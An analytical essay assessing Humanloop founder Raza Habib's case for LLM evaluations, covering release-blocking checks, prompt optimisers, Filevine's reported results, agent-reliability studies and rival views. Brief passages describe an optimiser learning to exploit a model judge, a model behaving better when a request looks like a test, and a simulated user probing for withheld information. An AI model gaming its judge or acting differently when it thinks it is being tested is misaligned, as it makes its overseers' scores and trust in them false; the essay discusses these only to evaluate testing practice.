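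### Blocking a release

Software can enforce the minimum scores that some of Habib's customers set. In the process he described in 2025, GitHub automatically triggers tests in Humanloop when an engineer proposes a change. Humanloop returns the scores and a comparison with the current version, and a score below the minimum blocks the change. Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD* (2026) offers the same kind of check. It also lets a team specify a dated version of the test set, so that harder cases added later don't block a change that would otherwise have passed.

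A check in GitHub won't run if a linguist releases a prompt directly from a browser-based editor, so the editor needs its own check. The team also has to decide which failures should stop a release. The notes to Bischof's episode of Humanloop's *High Agency* recommend using the metrics that matter rather than "just gaming a score". For the notetaker, a team might block any version that invents a budget but allow one whose summaries are slightly too long.

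### Automatic prompt optimisation

Once a team has tests, versions and logs, software can attempt the revisions itself. In January 2024, Habib told Practical AI that Humanloop might one day offer a customer a shorter prompt that scored about as well and cut costs by 40%. In June 2025, he described an unreleased optimiser that would revise the whole application, including its tools.

He said Humanloop's prototype was "currently outperforming" DSPy, an open-source framework for optimising prompts, and the best methods the company could find in academic papers. A few customers would try it first, and he hoped to release it to everyone within a few months. He expected people to be sceptical and planned to publish case studies at the launch. In the interview he gave no figures to support the claim that it outperformed the alternatives, and Humanloop doesn't appear to have published any before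 it closed that September.

The general method has better support. Dropbox used DSPy on the chat assistant in Dash, its search product. According to Dropbox's *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, its engineers improved their model judges by comparing them with human labels, then used the judges to optimise the assistant's instructions. Users saw significantly fewer incomplete answers, and the assistant used fewer tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Databricks, a data-software company, offers a similar optimiser in *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*.

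An optimiser that has access to the test cases can raise its score without improving the product. If one test call mentions a budget "per seat", the optimiser may add an instruction that fixes the result for that call but causes errors on others. Testing on held-out cases will expose this.

Held-out cases won't expose an optimiser that has learned to exploit the judge, because the same judge marks them. If 60% of summaries are good, the invented judge passes 73% of them all. Suppose the optimiser finds a confident style that gets 80% of the bad summaries past the judge, up from 40%. The pass rate rises to 89%, on the held-out cases as well, though the summaries are no better. To detect this, the team needs an expert to mark some of the new summaries, or a trial with real salespeople to see whether they still have to correct the budget.

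## Does the evidence support him? Customer results, rival views and newer models

Habib's most detailed success story is Filevine, which makes software that law firms use to manage cases from the first client meeting to the settlement or verdict. Brianna Connelly, Filevine's vice-president of data science, told most of the story in her 2025 talk with Habib. Filevine's AI extracts facts from case files, such as every visit and doctor in thousands of pages of medical records. Other features use those facts to draft demand letters and motions, so an extraction mistake spreads to every document that relies on it.

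In 2023 Filevine kept its prompts in its code, where they were hard to change. Its legal experts worked in ordinary documents, tried a few examples and judged the results by feel. By the time of the talk, the company had used Humanloop for well over a year.

### What Filevine measured

One project sorted documents by type. Lawyers often put many documents into a single PDF, so the team needed to know how much of each file the model had to read. It built a test set of 6,000 documents, tried inputs of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens and looked for the point where more text stopped helping. The team used LLM judges for a rough indication of quality. For exact figures, it compared the model's labels with known answers and calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's picks for a category that belonged there. Recall is the share of documents belonging in a category that the model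 found.

Connelly said that with about 60 categories, precision and recall were in the high 80s, and in the 90s for most documents. They stayed at about that level when the team expanded to 160 categories.

This is the strongest part of the story, because the team could check results against known correct answers and didn't have to trust a judge. Adding 100 categories could easily have worsened results on the original 60, and the test set would have shown that. Some categories may still be weak without the figures showing it. If 6,000 documents were spread evenly over 160 categories, each would have about 37. A model that found 33 of the 37 in one category would have a recall of 89%, with a 95% credible interval of about 75% to 96%.

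Connelly also said that within months of adopting Humanloop, Filevine's prompts went from about 50% completeness to the high 80s and 90s in most cases. In June 2025, Habib told MLOps Community that Filevine had gone from just over 50% accuracy to more than 90%, and that this would have been impossible without constant feedback from evals. But completeness and accuracy are different measures. If a medical file records 20 visits and the model lists 18 of them plus 6 that never happened, its list is 90% complete, but a quarter of the entries are false.

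Humanloop and Habib have also overstated Filevine's revenue growth. Humanloop headlined its case study with the claim that Filevine had doubled its annual revenue, but the figure below the headline covers only revenue from AI products. In 2024, Habib showed the narrower figure on a slide but spoke as if the whole company's revenue had roughly doubled. Doubling revenue from AI products is much easier when a company has just started selling them, and Filevine released six within a year. The first, which drafts demand letters, came out before Filevine used Humanloop, and it sold extremely well from the start.

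Nobody ran a comparison that would separate the effect of evaluation from everything else that changed. Filevine was also investing in its own AI infrastructure, its staff were gaining experience with prompts, and AI developers were releasing better models. Connelly's team could try a new model with a few clicks, so some of the improvement may have come from the newer models. Habib could fairly reply that one purpose of evaluation is to find out which model works best on legal documents.

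No one outside the two companies checked the figures either. Connelly had justified the spending on Humanloop to Filevine's leadership, and Humanloop sponsored the event where she spoke. Habib was selling what he recommended. He acknowledged this in his 2024 talk and pointed out that some companies build such tools themselves. The numbers may still be right, but a vendor has little reason to publish a case study about a customer whose evals made no difference, so the public is less likely to hear about those customers. Some of Habib's examples can't be checked at all, such as an unnamed company that he said was saving about $30 million a year on customer support.

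### Does unreliability hold products back?

Habib's case also depends on unreliability being a serious obstacle to putting LLM applications into production. One reason to expect this for agents is that errors accumulate across steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, ten steps all succeed about 60% of the time, as mentioned earlier, and twenty steps about 36% of the time. For ten steps to all succeed 95% of the time, each one has to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

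Real agents may do better than this. An agent that notices half of its mistakes and retries each of those once would complete all ten steps about 77% of the time. Failures may also cluster in the same tasks. If an agent gets every step right on 95% of tasks and every step wrong on the rest, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time, the same rate as each step.

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 described systems already in production or pilot use. Among practitioners with deployed systems, 38% ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, robustness and scalability, as their top challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The teams coped by limiting what their agents could do. In 68% of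 the deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. One company let its agent read live systems and write bug reports, but only engineers could change anything.

This fits Habib's account and the arithmetic of compounding errors. But every team interviewed already had an agent in production or a pilot, and the researchers found many participants through their own professional networks. The study is therefore good evidence of what worries teams that have deployed an agent, though it can't show how many others gave up because their agents were unreliable.

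Tests of the models support the same conclusion. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time will answer correctly on all of four independent tries only about 89% of the time.

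These percentages don't show how often ordinary products fail, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a text-only notetaker would probably do better. An agent might do worse, since the test covered only single replies.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did test agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks that involved actions such as issuing refunds, each five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. Over the two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on the research tasks. Many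 agents still had trouble with reworded instructions.

That doesn't mean the newest agents fail nearly as often as those of 2024. One part of the reliability score measures how consistent an agent's outcomes are, using the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that fails all five attempts scores 1, while one that succeeds on four scores 0.36, so this part of the score can fall as an agent improves. The researchers wanted to measure predictability separately from ability. On other measures, recent models had clearly improved. They broke the customer-service rules much less often, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

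The customer-service tasks also show that tests can contain errors. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the key. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. A product team that trusted the original set could have spent weeks trying to fix an agent that was already right.

### Can a team manage without formal tests?

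Developers who doubt the value of formal evaluation argue that a team can use its own product every day, fix whatever goes wrong and learn the rest from customers. Some evidence supports them. Filevine launched its first AI product while lawyers were still checking prompts by hand in spreadsheets, and 15 of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues had no set of test cases with expected outputs. Those 15 relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. One team used no automated checks and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

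Informal testing should work best when the developers are typical users themselves. A programmer building a coding tool knows what good code looks like, notices many mistakes immediately and can undo them. By contrast, one team in the interviews had built an agent for insurance approvals and learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' care.

Even defenders of evals rely heavily on daily use of the product. Chiara Caratelli, a data scientist at the technology group Prosus, said in MLOps Community's *Evals Aren't Useful?* (2025) that "nothing beats using the app and testing it". An agent can pick the right tool and pass its test while the customer struggles with a confusing screen. Her team started with a few test cases covering the main uses, had colleagues try the product, and turned the failures they found into new tests. It also built a second agent that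 simulated a stubborn user, spending four or five turns trying to get information the first agent was supposed to withhold.

Caratelli favoured releasing early to some users, because a team can't anticipate everything customers will do. But she wanted the team to agree beforehand which errors it could tolerate. A food-ordering agent can misunderstand a request and recover later in the conversation, but it may do serious harm if it wrongly tells someone with an allergy that a dish is safe. She also warned that a misleading evaluation is worse than none, since the team will believe nothing is wrong. Her own first LLM judges tended to approve everything until the team told them to look for errors.

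Developers are unlikely to find rare faults through their own daily use. Suppose one request in 500 goes badly wrong, and a developer makes 100 requests a week. She has an 82% chance of not seeing the fault that week, while a product with 100,000 requests a day produces about 200 such failures daily. A random test set of 200 cases would also miss the fault about two times out of three. Rare failures are therefore a better reason to monitor the product and test for known dangers than to build a general test set.

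The dispute is partly about what counts as an evaluation. Habib includes informal checks on a prototype and monitoring after release. By that definition, nearly all the teams interviewed were doing evaluation, so the claim that successful teams evaluate is close to trivial. His narrower advice, that a team needs a fixed set of test cases before release, is more useful and easier to dispute. In June 2025 he called evals "one part amongst many", but said he didn't think a team without good ones would get very far. However, fifteen teams had reached a pilot or a full release without a test set.

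They may have done so out of necessity. Some had no public data to use, and at least one spent months collecting and labelling its own. Others customised the agent so much for each client that no single test set would have suited them all. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI companies linked to a start-up accelerator. Only three had structured test sets with automated evaluation, seven had no explicit criteria, and 17 had little confidence in their evaluation. The survey is small and doesn't compare the companies' products, so it doesn't show whether the three with test sets built better ones.

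### Will better models remove the need?

In the June 2025 interview, the host, Demetrios Brinkmann, wondered whether evals and guardrails were an elaborate cage for models whose nature is to make things up. Habib agreed that some of the engineering was a stopgap for models that weren't yet smart or reliable enough. But he asked listeners to imagine renting Einstein through an API. A team would still have to work out what context he needed, tell him what it wanted and check that he was doing it as expected. It would have to check again after each change, because a new model might be more accurate but have a tone customers disliked. Habib said that software engineers routinely write tests, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

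A year earlier he had predicted that better models would make applications simpler. Developers often add routing and chains of prompts because a model is bad at choosing tools, and they can remove these once it improves. This prediction is compatible with his answer to Brinkmann, since a simple application still needs testing, but it implies that there will be less to test. In the earlier example, a better model that made the retrieval settings and tools unimportant would reduce the 120 possible versions to 15 combinations of model and prompt.

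The evidence supports both sides. Some of the teams interviewed in 2025 found that a newer model broke an agent they had tuned to the old one, and had to keep both models running. This supports Habib's advice to check after every change. But Kelly and colleagues found that the strongest of 12 representative models answered 92.4% of question groups consistently, while the weakest answered only 18.6% consistently. Few teams could expect to gain that much by rewriting prompts, so for a team using a weak model, switching to a better one may be the most effective way to improve reliability.

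Differences between versions also become harder to measure as models improve. Suppose a team tests each version on separate cases and uses the usual 5% significance level. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 70% to 80%, it needs about 290 cases per version. To detect an increase from 99% to 99.5%, which halves the failures, it needs about 4,700. A small test set that was useful with a mediocre model may therefore be almost useless with an excellent one, even if the remaining mistakes are serious.

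Habib's answer seems weakest on the need for a stated goal. A capable enough model could ask the salesperson what she wants from a summary, write the criteria itself and test its own work. Habib insisted in 2025 that software could never replace the user's taste, and she does have to supply the information about what she wants. But she could convey much of it through a conversation and a few corrections, as she would with a good new assistant, instead of a list of criteria and 100 marked examples. The company would still want an independent check, because a model that misunderstood the salesperson would build the same mistake into its criteria and then pass its own test.

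### What product evaluations don't measure

Habib's evaluations are designed to measure how well a product does a known task, not to find out whether the underlying model has dangerous capabilities. A notetaker for sales calls could pass every check on its summaries even if its model could help someone break into a computer network, because nothing in a sales call would prompt the model to do that.

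Reliability is also different from having acceptable goals. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks and value alignment out of their study, and warned that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intentions. Product teams do test for some misuse, as Caratelli's did with its stubborn user, but mostly for abuses they have already thought of. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality ahead of security and relied largely on restrictions such as read-only access. In the researchers' survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

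Offline evaluation also assumes that a model behaves the same way on test cases as on real requests. If a model behaved better when a request looked like a test, the scores would be too high, and adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help. A team could compare its offline scores with scores on live traffic, but lower live scores could also mean that real users ask harder questions.

When Habib joined Anthropic in August 2025, he said Humanloop had focused from its earliest days on helping developers build AI applications "safely and effectively", according to *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up*. He doesn't appear to have commented publicly on evaluation since then. AI Engineer's profile of him lists only his 2024 talk.
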